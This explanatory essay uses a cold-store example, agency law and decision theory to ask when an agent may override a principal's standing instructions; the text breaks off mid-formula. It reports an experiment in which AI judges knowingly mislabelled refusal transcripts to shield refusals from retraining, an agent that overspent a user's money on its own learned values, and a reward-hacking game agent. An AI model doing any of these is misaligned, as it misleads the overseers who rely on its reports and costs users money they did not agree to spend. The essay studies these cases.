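# When an agent should override its principal's standing instructions on new information, and how the principal can judge that choice afterwards

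## Standing instructions, new information and overrides

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a broker does for a client or an AI system does for the company that runs it. Principals cannot be present for every decision, so they leave instructions. Sometimes the agent later learns something that makes following an instruction look like a mistake. Whether the agent should then override the instruction, and how the principal can judge that choice afterwards, is an old problem in law and economics and a newer one for people who build AI systems.

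The example of a cold store illustrates most of the problem. The owner of some perishable goods goes away and tells her agent to sell nothing before she returns. While she is gone, the agent gets evidence that the refrigeration has failed. The goods are still sound. They will be worth 100 when she returns if the refrigeration works, and 0 if it has failed. A buyer will pay 60 for them now, whether or not it has failed.

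| | Refrigeration works | Refrigeration has failed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the goods | 100 | 0 | $100(1-p)$ |
| Sell now | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Here $p$ is the probability of failure, given everything the agent knows. Selling is better than holding when $60 > 100(1-p)$, or $p > 0.4$. At $p = 0.1$, holding is worth 90, so selling for 60 loses 30. At $p = 0.7$, holding is worth 30, so selling for 60 gains 30.

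The comparison assumes that the owner cares only about the average outcome in money, that the agent's $p$ is reasonably accurate, that the payoffs of 100, 0 and 60 are correct, and that no other course is open. It also gives no weight to her having said no. The threshold of 0.4 therefore shows which of the two acts has the higher expected payoff, but not whether the agent may sell.

### Following, filling a gap, overriding and asking

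Suppose the agent puts $p$ at 0.7. It can follow the instruction and leave the goods where they are, call an engineer, or move the goods to a neighbour's cold store. The owner said nothing about the last two, so they fill a gap in the instructions. Agency law can allow such acts. Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching texts, reproduces the rule that an agent's authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act.

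Selling, by contrast, is an override if the agent knows that the owner meant her ban to hold even through a breakdown. An override is knowingly acting against a standing instruction as the principal meant it, so an agent that sells because it forgot the ban has made a mistake rather than overridden it. If the owner only wanted to stop the agent from chasing a good price, a sale to rescue the goods may not go against what she meant. The agent therefore has to interpret the instruction before it can know whether it is overriding it.

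The agent can also ring the owner, lay out the evidence and do what she decides. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, requires the agent to take binding steps only within the authority granted and to ask before exceeding it. Asking is one way to defer. Another is to hold the goods without asking at $p = 0.7$, where the agent's own estimate favours a sale but it leaves the owner's decision standing. At $p = 0.1$ the agent isn't deferring when it holds the goods, because it would choose to hold them anyway.

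### Principals, agents and corrigibility

The legal definition of agency rests on consent and control. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal shows that she agrees to have an agent act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The definition in DeMott and Tan's (2025) introduction to the common law of agency also includes the agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations. The agreement need not be written. It can be oral or implied, according to the Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a US appeals court's plain-language version of the definition.

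Economists instead emphasize the agency problem, which Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency*, describes as arising when a principal engages an agent to take discretionary actions that affect her wealth and that she can observe only imperfectly. Because the owner can't fully observe what the agent did, she will find it hard to judge the agent's choice when she gets home.

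An AI system can be in the same position as an agent without being one in the legal sense. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the whole relation between people and AI systems as delegation. One party can also be both agent and principal. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who delegates to a wealth manager, who commissions and supervises an AI system.

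A standing instruction, such as "Sell nothing before I return", governs future cases until the principal changes it, unlike a one-off order such as "Give this crate to the driver". For AI agents, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a "mandate", which is close to a bundle of standing instructions. The principal creates this record of the agent's goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints, and can revoke it. Instructions in actual use can conflict. According to *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026), the guidelines for an AI agent at one university lab included both "Ask first", for anything it was uncertain about, and "Be resourceful before asking", and the system enforced no priority between them. An agent with an odd temperature reading could use these guidelines to justify either ringing the owner or not ringing her.

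New information is evidence that the agent gets after the principal gives an instruction and that bears on whether following the instruction still serves her. One example is a compressor alarm. If the agent already knew about a fault when she left, that fault isn't new information, though the agent should have told her about it.

Deference means leaving a decision to the principal even when the agent estimates that a different choice would be better. Critch and Krueger illustrate it with a doctor who is confident that her patient should take an anaesthetic to help him sleep but expects him to refuse. The law requires his consent, so she asks him instead of slipping the drug in with his other medicines. They also think deference can do harm. If an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid deferred to a single person on whether to shut it down, many people could suffer or die.

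Corrigibility is a different property, and it is easy to run the two together. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives that a goal-directed system has by default to resist one. They ask at least four things of such a system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
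- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new systems that it builds.

The list does not include carrying out every instruction. An agent that disobeys the owner by selling the goods may still be corrigible in this sense if it reports the sale at once and accepts dismissal. Concealing a broken off-switch makes an agent incorrigible, even if it obeys her for years. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines corrigibility more strictly, requiring the agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, so the sale itself would count against the agent. The earlier definition is more useful for thinking about overrides because it separates disobedience from resistance to correction.

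*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar position. It ranks safety first among its priorities (Fortune, January 2026). It defines being open to oversight as not actively undermining the people who act as a legitimate check on the system, for instance when they tell it to stop. This does not require blind obedience.

### Why instructions go out of date

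In economics, the ideal contract covers every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people routinely fail to write one. Some circumstances are impossible to imagine in advance, to describe clearly enough or to verify afterwards, and for others, drafting the terms costs more than it is worth. Even an agreement that looks complete usually isn't. For example, parties who agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars do not intend delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

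Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems are in the same position when they specify a reward, the score that a system learns to maximise. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the point-earning targets without finishing the race, which the designers had not foreseen.

But an omission need not be careless. Suppose the owner puts the chance of a breakdown during her trip at 1 in 100. Her ban is then right when she gives it, since holding is worth 99 against 60. An exception for breakdowns, applied without error, would be worth $0.01 \times 60 = 0.6$ to her. If that is less than the effort of thinking it through and explaining it, she is better off leaving it out.

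The owner cannot use facts that arrive after she gives the instruction. Her instruction fits a $p$ of 0.01, but $p$ may now be 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave terms open on purpose for this reason, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Renegotiating requires both parties to be in touch, and an owner who is at sea, or asleep when a decision is due within the hour, cannot revise her instruction.

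Some instructions fit badly from the start because relevant information never reached the agent. In the wealth-management case, information passes from the client to a recorded mandate and then to the AI system. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* points out that whatever the client omits stays unknown at the later stages unless clarification or other evidence supplies it. The agent may have trouble telling such an omission from a change in the facts, since in both cases its instruction does not seem to suit the situation.

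Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's actual authority ends when events should lead the agent reasonably to conclude that the principal would no longer assent to its acting. Because this rule takes permission away, an agent told to sell could rely on it to stop selling, but an agent told not to sell gets no obvious licence from it to do so. The same rules also require the agent to follow all of the principal's lawful instructions.

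### Why principals give firm instructions anyway

An owner may say "sell nothing" rather than "use your judgement", even though instructions are bound to miss things, because she doesn't trust the agent's judgement. Ordinary error rates can justify her distrust. Suppose again that the refrigeration breaks down on 1 trip in 100, and that the agent always spots a real breakdown but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the trips when the refrigeration is fine. On each false alarm, it sells goods worth 100 for 60. Letting the agent sell on its own judgement gains her an average of 0.6 per trip from real breakdowns and loses her $0.99 \times 0.05 \times 40 = 1.98$ from false alarms. The flat ban is better for her unless the false-alarm rate is below about 1.5%.

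Formal work points in a similar direction. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that infers what an imperfect human wants can do better than one that blindly obeys her if its model of her is right, but may do worse if the model omits things she cares about. They advise erring towards obedience for now.

She may also distrust the agent's aims. An agent on commission has a reason to conclude too readily that a refrigerator is broken. Sitkoff worries more generally that agents will favour their own interests where these diverge from the principal's, and he thinks incentive pay reduces the problem without removing it. He also warns that limiting the agent's discretion is a poor solution, because it defeats the purpose of hiring an expert. An AI system earns no commission, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a similar conflict of interest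 whenever the reward it pursues differs from what people value.

Firm rules are useful even where trust is fairly high. Anthropic says that clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, do not rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make manipulation harder. All of these advantages apply to the cold store. The owner can check whether the agent obeyed a flat ban on selling by counting the crates when she returns, and a buyer who wants cheap goods gains nothing by tampering with the thermometer if the agent will not sell at any temperature. Anthropic still prefers to cultivate judgement in most matters, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It thinks firm rules make most sense where errors would be very costly, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

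The principal may also know something relevant that it has not told the agent. Suppose the owner has insurance that pays 80 if the goods spoil. Holding is then worth $100(1-p) + 80p = 100 - 20p$, which never falls below 80, so selling at 60 is never worthwhile. An agent that sells at $p = 0.7$ because it doesn't know about the insurance has calculated correctly but left out the insurance payment. Anthropic gives a similar reason for wanting Claude to follow its more specific guidelines, which often reflect context that Claude lacks by default.

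The reason behind an instruction matters because new information addresses some of these reasons better than others. An engineer's written report that the compressor is dead largely addresses a worry about false alarms. It also partly addresses a worry about commissions, if the engineer is independent. But it doesn't help if the principal gave the instruction because of an insurance policy that the agent has never heard of.

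### Two questions about an override

When may the agent depart from a standing instruction? And what can the principal later establish about that choice?

Results alone do not settle the second question. The owner comes home to find 60 in the account and an empty store. If someone has since replaced the compressor, she may never learn whether it had failed, or what the agent had reason to believe at the time. Sitkoff gives the example of a house that does not sell, where the homeowner can seldom tell whether the estate agent was lazy, the price too high or the market slow. Even when the owner does learn how things stood, the result may have been due to luck. An override is justified if it was reasonable on the evidence and options the agent had when it acted. A sale at $p = 0.7$ with the owner out of reach may therefore be justified even if the refrigeration proves to have been sound and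 the sale cost her 40. An override is vindicated if it turned out better than compliance would have, so a sale on a groundless hunch is vindicated, by 60, if the refrigeration had in fact failed.

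## Deciding whether the instruction covers the new situation

Before the agent asks whether to disobey the owner, it has to decide whether she meant "Sell nothing before I return" to apply during a breakdown. A better estimate of $p$ won't help it decide, because $p$ is about the compressor, not what she meant.

Deborah DeMott (2014) explains in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* that, under agency law, an agent should interpret an instruction in light of what it reasonably believes the principal wants when it acts. So if the owner gave her ban on Monday and the alarm sounds on Thursday, the agent has to consider what she wants on Thursday. Her wishes may also differ from her interests. If the agent knows that she would rather lose the goods than let this particular buyer have them, then she wants it to hold them, even if that costs her 60.

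### What the Restatement requires

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, whose drafting DeMott led as Reporter, contains the same idea. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, in line with what the principal has communicated to it, that she wishes it to act that way.

Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, sets two standards for a reasonable interpretation. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, it must read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of, and its fiduciary duty to act loyally for her benefit.

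An illustration in the Restatement shows why the principal's known meaning comes first. A photographer allows his business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. She understands from what he has told her that she may not make any other agreement that binds him. A magazine then sends a cheque with a printed notice that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. His permission literally covers endorsing the cheque, but she knows he did not mean to let her give up his claims, so by the first standard she has no authority to release them.

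Section 8.09 requires the agent to act only within its actual authority, as well as to obey lawful instructions. If the agent reasonably concludes that the owner's ban did not extend to breakdowns, selling the goods would not disobey her, but the agent would still need authority to sell. It would have that authority only if the sale were necessary or incidental to her objectives. A reasonable agent could think it was if she hired the agent to look after the value of her stock, but that is much harder to argue if she hired the agent only to keep the door locked. She might ratify the sale later, but the agent cannot treat that possibility as permission.

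The agent's belief must also be real and reasonable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the Restatement's commentary, under which an agent has no authority for an act if it did not believe the act was permitted, or had no reasonable basis for believing so. An agent that sells the goods while convinced that the ban applies therefore can't justify the sale with a more generous reading that it thinks of afterwards.

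An agent's discretion depends heavily on how specific the principal's instructions were. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands her assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays 150 dollars for FedEx, though UPS would have charged 100 and the postal service 75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of direction. If the boss had said "send it by post", the assistant would have needed some reason to think she didn't mean it, such as a postal strike. The owner's ban on selling is more like "send it by post" than the open-ended errand, because it names the act the agent is considering and forbids it.

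### "Buy no more horses"

In DeMott's example, the owner of a menagerie tells her agent, "Buy no more horses." That instruction can cover some later situations and not others.

Suppose an owner has told her agent "no more horses", and then a horse on exhibit dies. The order could mean no purchases at all, or no increase in the number of horses. If the stable was full when she gave the order, and she still expects visitors to find a horse on show, the agent can reasonably interpret the order as a cap and replace the dead horse. If the agent knows that she is short of money or wants to stop exhibiting horses, replacing it overrides the order, even if she never considered that a horse might die.

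Suppose an owner has told her agent to buy no more horses, and someone offers the agent one cheaply. She probably had such offers in mind, since there is little point in banning purchases unless the agent will sometimes find a horse that looks worth buying. Buying it would therefore override her instruction. The answer is less clear if she gave the ban because horses had become too expensive. A general fall in prices could then change what she wants now, but one bargain is weak evidence of such a fall, so the agent would do better to ask her.

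The agent might also think that the order is a mistake, perhaps because it believes that horses draw the crowds. It has learned nothing about what she meant, so if it buys a horse because of that opinion, it overrides her, however good the opinion is. It can still tell her that she is wrong. But if the agent knows that she said "horses" by a slip of the tongue and meant "zebras", her known meaning governs, and buying a horse does not go against it.

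Finally, an agent can harm the principal while obeying her words. Suppose the agent knows she gave the order to cut her feed bills, and it rents ten horses because renting isn't buying. This fits her words, but it is an override because the agent knowingly defeats what she meant. Now suppose the agent knows she meant only to cap the number, and it leaves the exhibit empty through the busiest month of the year. This is not an override, because the order as she meant it allowed a replacement without requiring one. The agent has still failed at its job of stocking the menagerie, and it can't defend itself by pointing to her exact words when it knew what she meant by them.

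The breakdown in the cold store looks more like the dead horse than the cheap one. A ban on selling guards against tempting offers, and 60 for goods that should fetch 100 isn't tempting. Since the breakdown, though, holding the goods may no longer preserve them. But this comparison helps the agent only if it has reason to think the owner wanted the goods kept for their value. If another trader claims to own the crates, for instance, the owner may want no sale at all until they have settled the dispute.

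### Purposes that the agent sees only in part

The agent usually has to infer a purpose from incomplete knowledge, and DeMott gives an example of how this can go wrong. A military patrol comes upon an unguarded enemy general. Suppose its orders are only to observe and report. The patrol might infer that its commander would want the general captured, because that would help win the war. But the commander may know of peace talks that the patrol has never heard of, and a capture could wreck them.

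The patrol can judge fairly well whether an act serves the immediate purpose of its orders, which is to find out where the enemy is, but it is badly placed to judge whether the act serves the war as a whole, because that depends on facts that reach the commander and not the patrol. In general, the broader the purpose an agent appeals to, the more facts could upset its inference, and the more of those facts the principal is likely to know and the agent not to know. Broad purposes also justify too much. "She wants to be better off" would support selling the goods at $p = 0.7$, but it would also support selling them on a day when the refrigeration is fine and putting the money into something more profitable. The narrower purpose, "She wants the goods to keep their value until she returns", would support only the first sale.

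Under the Restatement, the patrol's reading of its instructions has to be reasonable given the circumstances of which it has notice. It doesn't have to know about the secret talks, because it has no notice of them. But it does have notice that commanders keep secrets, and a reasonable patrol would consider that before deciding what the commander must want.

In the cold store example, the agent knows more than the owner about the compressor, but the owner knows more about her debts, her insurance and her promises to customers. From an engineer's report, the agent learns still more about the compressor but nothing about the owner's circumstances. An agent that has kept her accounts for ten years can therefore infer her wishes more confidently than one she hired last week, even if both have read the same report.

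### Preferences that the agent thinks don't matter

In the horse and patrol examples, the agent may be unsure what the principal wants. DeMott and the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt disagree about a case in which the agent is sure. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes DeMott's question of whether an agent may disregard known preferences that are immaterial to the principal's economic interests when it believes that acting on them would be misguided. For example, the owner might want her crates stacked by colour, but the agent thinks this is silly and stacks them by size.

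Letting the agent do this has some merit, since it means well, the owner loses no money, and she may never care. But DeMott regards control as fundamental to the definition of agency, and instructions as central to control. On that view, the principal needs no economic reason for her preferences, and an agent that follows only the preferences it finds sensible has taken over part of a decision that belongs to her.

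The second argument seems better, at least for deciding what counts as an override. The agent knows the preference, so the meaning is not in doubt, and stacking the crates by size is a small override. It might be harmless, but the agent is a poor judge of which preferences are harmless to ignore. The owner may, for example, use the colours to keep track of which supplier she has paid.

DeMott's account still leaves agents plenty of discretion in other cases. She notes that principals sometimes leave instructions ambiguous on purpose, because they expect the agent's training to help it decide better than they could when the time comes. An agent that uses its judgement in such a gap is doing what the principal wanted. But DeMott says that, without the principal's consent, an agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities for its own benefit or a third party's. If the agent in the cold store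 stands to earn a commission, it should be especially suspicious of a reading of the ban that lets it sell.

### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts explains why principals leave gaps. They also say that people fill these gaps with implied terms, drawn from the many things outside the contract that people rely on, such as law, custom and shared culture.

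Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. Someone leaves a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it, because everyone would understand that the job includes not smashing the employer's property. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI systems that can use this kind of shared understanding to fill in an incomplete objective, as people do, instead of hoping to write complete objectives.

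The Restatement's standard of a "reasonable person in the agent's position" works for human agents because a reasonable person already has a lot of shared understanding, most of which nobody has to explain. When the agent is a machine, somebody has to ensure that it has that understanding and uses it.

Kolt notes that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote before AI agents were built the way they are now. Today's agents run on language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they would very likely know that people don't want their vases broken. But an agent may know a convention and still fail to apply it. Desai and Riedl mention a hypothetical agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The ticket could help to obtain the ingredients, but almost nobody who gave that instruction would want it.

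Another of Desai and Riedl's examples is more troubling because the result looks fine. A user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under 450 dollars, and it buys one with all the required features for 350. Another seller had an identical model for 300, but the agent chose the first seller for its public commitment to ending animal cruelty, which matched values the agent had learned in training. The user had not specified a seller, and the agent filled the gap with a value the user had not expressed, which cost the user 50 dollars. Since the purchase came in under the limit, the user may never find out. Desai and Riedl also describe a version in which the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. They consider that version more egregious, though the user loses the same amount.

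### Applying agency law to AI agents

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this body of law is useful for AI agents. Kolt uses it to identify problems and does not claim that it already binds such systems. His example is an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" from an investment of $100,000. The user has not told the agent which platform to use, which customers to target, or what kinds of transactions it may enter. The agent will have to interpret the instruction, and Kolt thinks that simple rules, such as one against breaking the law, will help but won't be enough. He suggests adding a general duty of loyalty to the user and training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, which should make them more likely to ask. He recognises that questions take up the principal's time and can undo some of the benefit of delegating.

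Desai and Riedl are more sceptical of borrowing from the law directly. They treat agency law as a description of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering that would achieve the same ends. Developers commonly train AI systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the user and disclosure of whether the agent is acting on the user's behalf. They think helpfulness is not enough. In the phonograph purchase, for example, the agent helped the user but put something else ahead of the user's interest in a lower price.

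Their main objection to treating software as a human agent is that the legal relationship depends on consent and fear of penalties, which software lacks. Human agents consent to act for the principal and can lose pay, be sued or go to prison for exceeding their authority. *AI agent agency*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, similarly argues that applying agency law to AI agents is misleading because they differ structurally from human agents. It also rejects the suggestion that the law can straightforwardly solve the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

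The Restatement's commentary supports the objectors. It treats computer programs as instruments of their users, which cannot be agents in the legal sense "at present". Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but cites scholars who dispute it. Some of them point out that agency law has always had to deal with agents who use their own intelligence and sometimes act directly against instructions.

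An AI agent also has to know whose instruction it is reading before it can ask what that person meant, which is a separate problem from how it should rank competing commands. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, as Desai and Riedl describe them, a model follows the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. They infer that a shopping assistant under these rules would legally be the agent of the company that deploys it, not of the shopper. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that what she calls shadow principals undermine the goals of agency law for AI agents, but she wants to rework the law's tools rather than abandon them.

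The objection is strongest against the parts of agency law that depend on consent or penalties, and much weaker against the rules of interpretation. A company can instruct its AI agent to follow a principal's known meaning first and a reasonable reading second, and can test whether it does so, without assuming that the agent has consented to anything or fears a court.

One element of those rules is hard to apply to AI agents. The Restatement requires the agent to actually believe that the principal wishes it to act, and Kolt observes that finding out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. A principal can compare the agent's reading with the one a reasonable person would have reached from the same messages, but she will find it much harder to tell whether the agent really read the instruction that way or produced the reading afterwards to explain its choice.

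### A short test

Before it treats an act as interpretation, an agent can put four questions to itself.

1. **What was the instruction for?** The agent should use the narrowest purpose that explains the instruction, since it can more easily be wrong about a broad one.
2. **What does it know about the principal's preferences?** A preference that she has expressed outweighs one that the agent infers, including when the agent can see no point to it.
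3. **Did she foresee this change?** If she had it in mind and made no exception for it, the instruction probably covers it. If she did not foresee it, the agent has to go by her purpose and preferences.
4. **Is the agent reading its own view into her words?** One check is whether it would read them the same way if it wanted the opposite outcome.

The third question needs care because an instruction can lack an exception for more than one reason. The owner surely knew that refrigerators break down, but she may have thought a breakdown too unlikely to be worth discussing. Or she may have considered breakdowns and decided that the agent would raise too many false alarms, in which case she meant the ban to hold even during apparent breakdowns.

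What she said on leaving might show whether the instruction covers the new situation. If she said, "Prices will be higher when I'm back, so sell nothing", she wanted a better price. An agent with no commission at stake, and no sign that she had other reasons, can reasonably conclude that she did not mean for it to let the goods spoil. If she said, "That alarm is always going off, so sell nothing", she foresaw the alarm, and selling because of it would override her instruction.

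Often she will have given no reason, and the agent will not be able to tell which she meant. It should then assume that the ban covers the breakdown. If that assumption is wrong, the agent will ask an unnecessary question or look for a justification it didn't need, and at worst it will lose goods that she would have let it sell. If it wrongly assumes that the ban doesn't apply, it will override her while believing that it is carrying out her wishes, so it will not ask whether the override is justified.

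## Testing the new information before acting on it

Suppose the agent has concluded that the owner's ban covers a breakdown, so selling the goods would override it. Before weighing a sale, the agent should ask whether the information that made it think of selling is true, whether it is new to the owner, whether it changes the best action, and who gains if the agent believes it.

### What an alarm is worth

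Suppose that the refrigeration breaks down in 2% of weeks. An alarm sounds in 95% of the weeks with a breakdown, but also in 5% of the weeks without one. An agent that hears the alarm might think that a breakdown is now about 95% likely. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a much lower figure:

$$p = \frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.019}{0.068} \approx 0.28$$

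At this $p$, holding the goods is worth about 72 and selling them is worth 60, so the agent should hold. The alarm is rarely wrong, but breakdowns are even rarer, so most alarms are false.

Now suppose that a second alarm sounds too. It has the same error rates as the first and works independently of it.

$$p = \frac{0.02 \times 0.95^2}{0.02 \times 0.95^2 + 0.98 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.88$$

Holding is now worth only 12, so selling is much better.

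Before any alarm, the odds of a breakdown are 1 to 49. An alarm is 19 times as likely to sound in a week with a breakdown as in a week without one, so each alarm multiplies the odds by 19. One alarm makes them 19 to 49, and two make them 361 to 49. The 0.4 threshold for selling corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. Reaching it means multiplying the initial odds by about 33, which takes two alarms.

The difference adds up over 1,000 weeks if the agent follows the same rule with a fresh load of goods each week. About 20 of those weeks will have a breakdown. Each sale during a breakdown gains 60 compared with holding, and each needless sale loses 40.

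| Rule | Sales during a breakdown | Needless sales | Result compared with always holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell on one alarm | 19 | 49 | −820 |
| Sell only on two alarms | 18 | 2 or 3 | +985 |

If the agent waits for two alarms, it misses about one more breakdown but avoids more than 46 needless sales. A flat ban is again better for the owner than selling on a single alarm, but requiring two alarms would be better than either.

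These figures hold only if the two alarms are independent. If they share a power supply, for example, a dip in voltage might set off both. The next table shows how the figures change as false alarms coincide more often, assuming the alarms still detect real breakdowns independently.

| Sound weeks in which both alarms go off | $p$ after two alarms | Result of the two-alarm rule over 1,000 weeks |
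|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (independent alarms) | 0.88 | +985 |
| 1% | 0.65 | +691 |
| 3% | 0.38 | −93 |

The rule stops being worthwhile once both alarms go off in more than about 2.8% of weeks without a breakdown. If the second alarm only repeats the reading from the first alarm's thermometer, it adds no information, so $p$ stays at 0.28 and the agent loses 820 while believing that it has confirmed every breakdown. The agent would learn more by putting an ordinary thermometer among the crates, because whatever causes a false alarm is unlikely to affect that thermometer too.

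### Whether it is news, and whether it matters

With these error rates, each alarm sounds in three or four weeks of every year. An owner who has run the store for some time knows this, so she had probably allowed for a lone alarm when she told the agent to sell nothing. A lone alarm is new information to the agent this week, but it wouldn't make her reconsider. Two alarms sound together about once a year, and she may never have thought about what the agent should do then. She may also know things she never mentioned, which the agent can't learn by checking the refrigerator.

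Information can be true and new to the owner and still not change what the agent should do. One alarm makes a breakdown 14 times as likely as it was before, but holding is still the better choice. The agent should therefore consider whether $p$ has crossed 0.4, rather than how surprising the evidence is. That threshold depends on the prices. If the buyer raised his offer to 75 after one alarm, selling would have the higher expected payoff, even though the agent would have learned nothing more about the refrigeration. But the owner may have had better offers in mind when she banned sales.

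### Who gains if the agent believes it

The buyer makes a profit of 40 if the agent wrongly believes that the refrigeration has failed. Suppose the buyer says, after one alarm, that the crates feel warm. If he would say this in 90% of breakdowns but also in 60% of weeks when the refrigeration works, his remark multiplies the odds of a breakdown by only 1.5. That raises $p$ from 0.28 to 0.37, which is still too low to justify selling. If he would say it whatever the state of the crates, the agent should ignore the remark.

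Tampering is a more serious problem. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only when nobody is trying to set off the alarm. A buyer who knows that the agent sells on two alarms could warm both sensors. If he managed this in 3% of sound weeks, the rule would become a losing one, just as it would with a shared fault.

The agent may also have a stake in the conclusion, which can affect its judgment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models read transcripts of another model refusing its operator's instructions and labelled each one as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the judges read that this label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers attached the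 same consequence to the opposite label, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3% on the same transcripts.

Some of the judges wrote that the model had refused and then gave the false label anyway, so they were acting on a conflicting aim and had not simply misunderstood the transcripts. Models from other developers gave the false label much less often, 1.1% to 14.4% of the time. But the researchers had picked refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and other subjects might have produced a different ranking.

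The agent can check its evidence the same way it checks its reading of the ban, by asking whether it would still accept the same signs of a breakdown if a breakdown meant earning no commission.

### Why overrides attract errors

An agent will tend to overestimate the value of the overrides it chooses, even if it has no stake in the outcome and its estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, that option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so on average it turns out worse than estimated. *Optimizer's curse*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the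 three estimates will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

The same thing happens when an agent overrides an instruction only if its estimate favours doing so. Suppose that overriding would change the principal's payoff by −30 on average across all the occasions when the agent could do it, with a standard deviation of 20. The agent estimates this change with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 20, and both the change and the error are normally distributed. If the agent overrides whenever its estimate is above zero, it will do so on about 14% of occasions. On those occasions it will expect the principal to gain about 15 on average, but the principal will actually lose about 8, even though the agent's estimates are right on average across all occasions.

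The agent can correct for this by combining each estimate with the value of a typical override. In this example, the two deserve equal weight because the true values vary as much as the errors do. An estimate of +10 should then become −10, halfway between +10 and the typical value of −30. The agent should override only when its original estimate is above +30.

Smith and Winkler recommend a more general version of this correction. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published similar work a year after Smith and Winkler, points out that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which information about the whole group of options helps to correct the estimate of each one. The calculation with the alarms already includes such a correction, because it starts from the 2% base rate. An agent that has used Bayes' rule with accurate figures therefore doesn't need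 to mark down its answer of 0.88 again. If it has guessed the base rate or the alarms' error rates, it does need to mark the answer down, because it is most likely to sell when its guesses overstate the chance of a breakdown.

Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures in their article on the optimizer's curse but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If one option is far better than the rest, errors seldom decide which one the agent picks, so the curse matters most when the options are close in value. An agent that considers many ways of departing from its instructions should also be more careful than one that considers a single way, because with more options, at least one is more likely to look good by mistake.

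### When several agents could act

Now suppose the owner has left keys with five agents, each of whom has an independent alarm and sells the goods when it sounds. In a week when the refrigeration is fine, the chance that at least one of them sells is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single agent. Each of the five is as careful as the single agent, but a mistake by any one of them is enough to lose the goods.

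Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this problem its name. In their model, $N$ agents all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take some step whose true value is $V^*$. Each estimates that value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability that at least one agent takes a harmful step is

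$$1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

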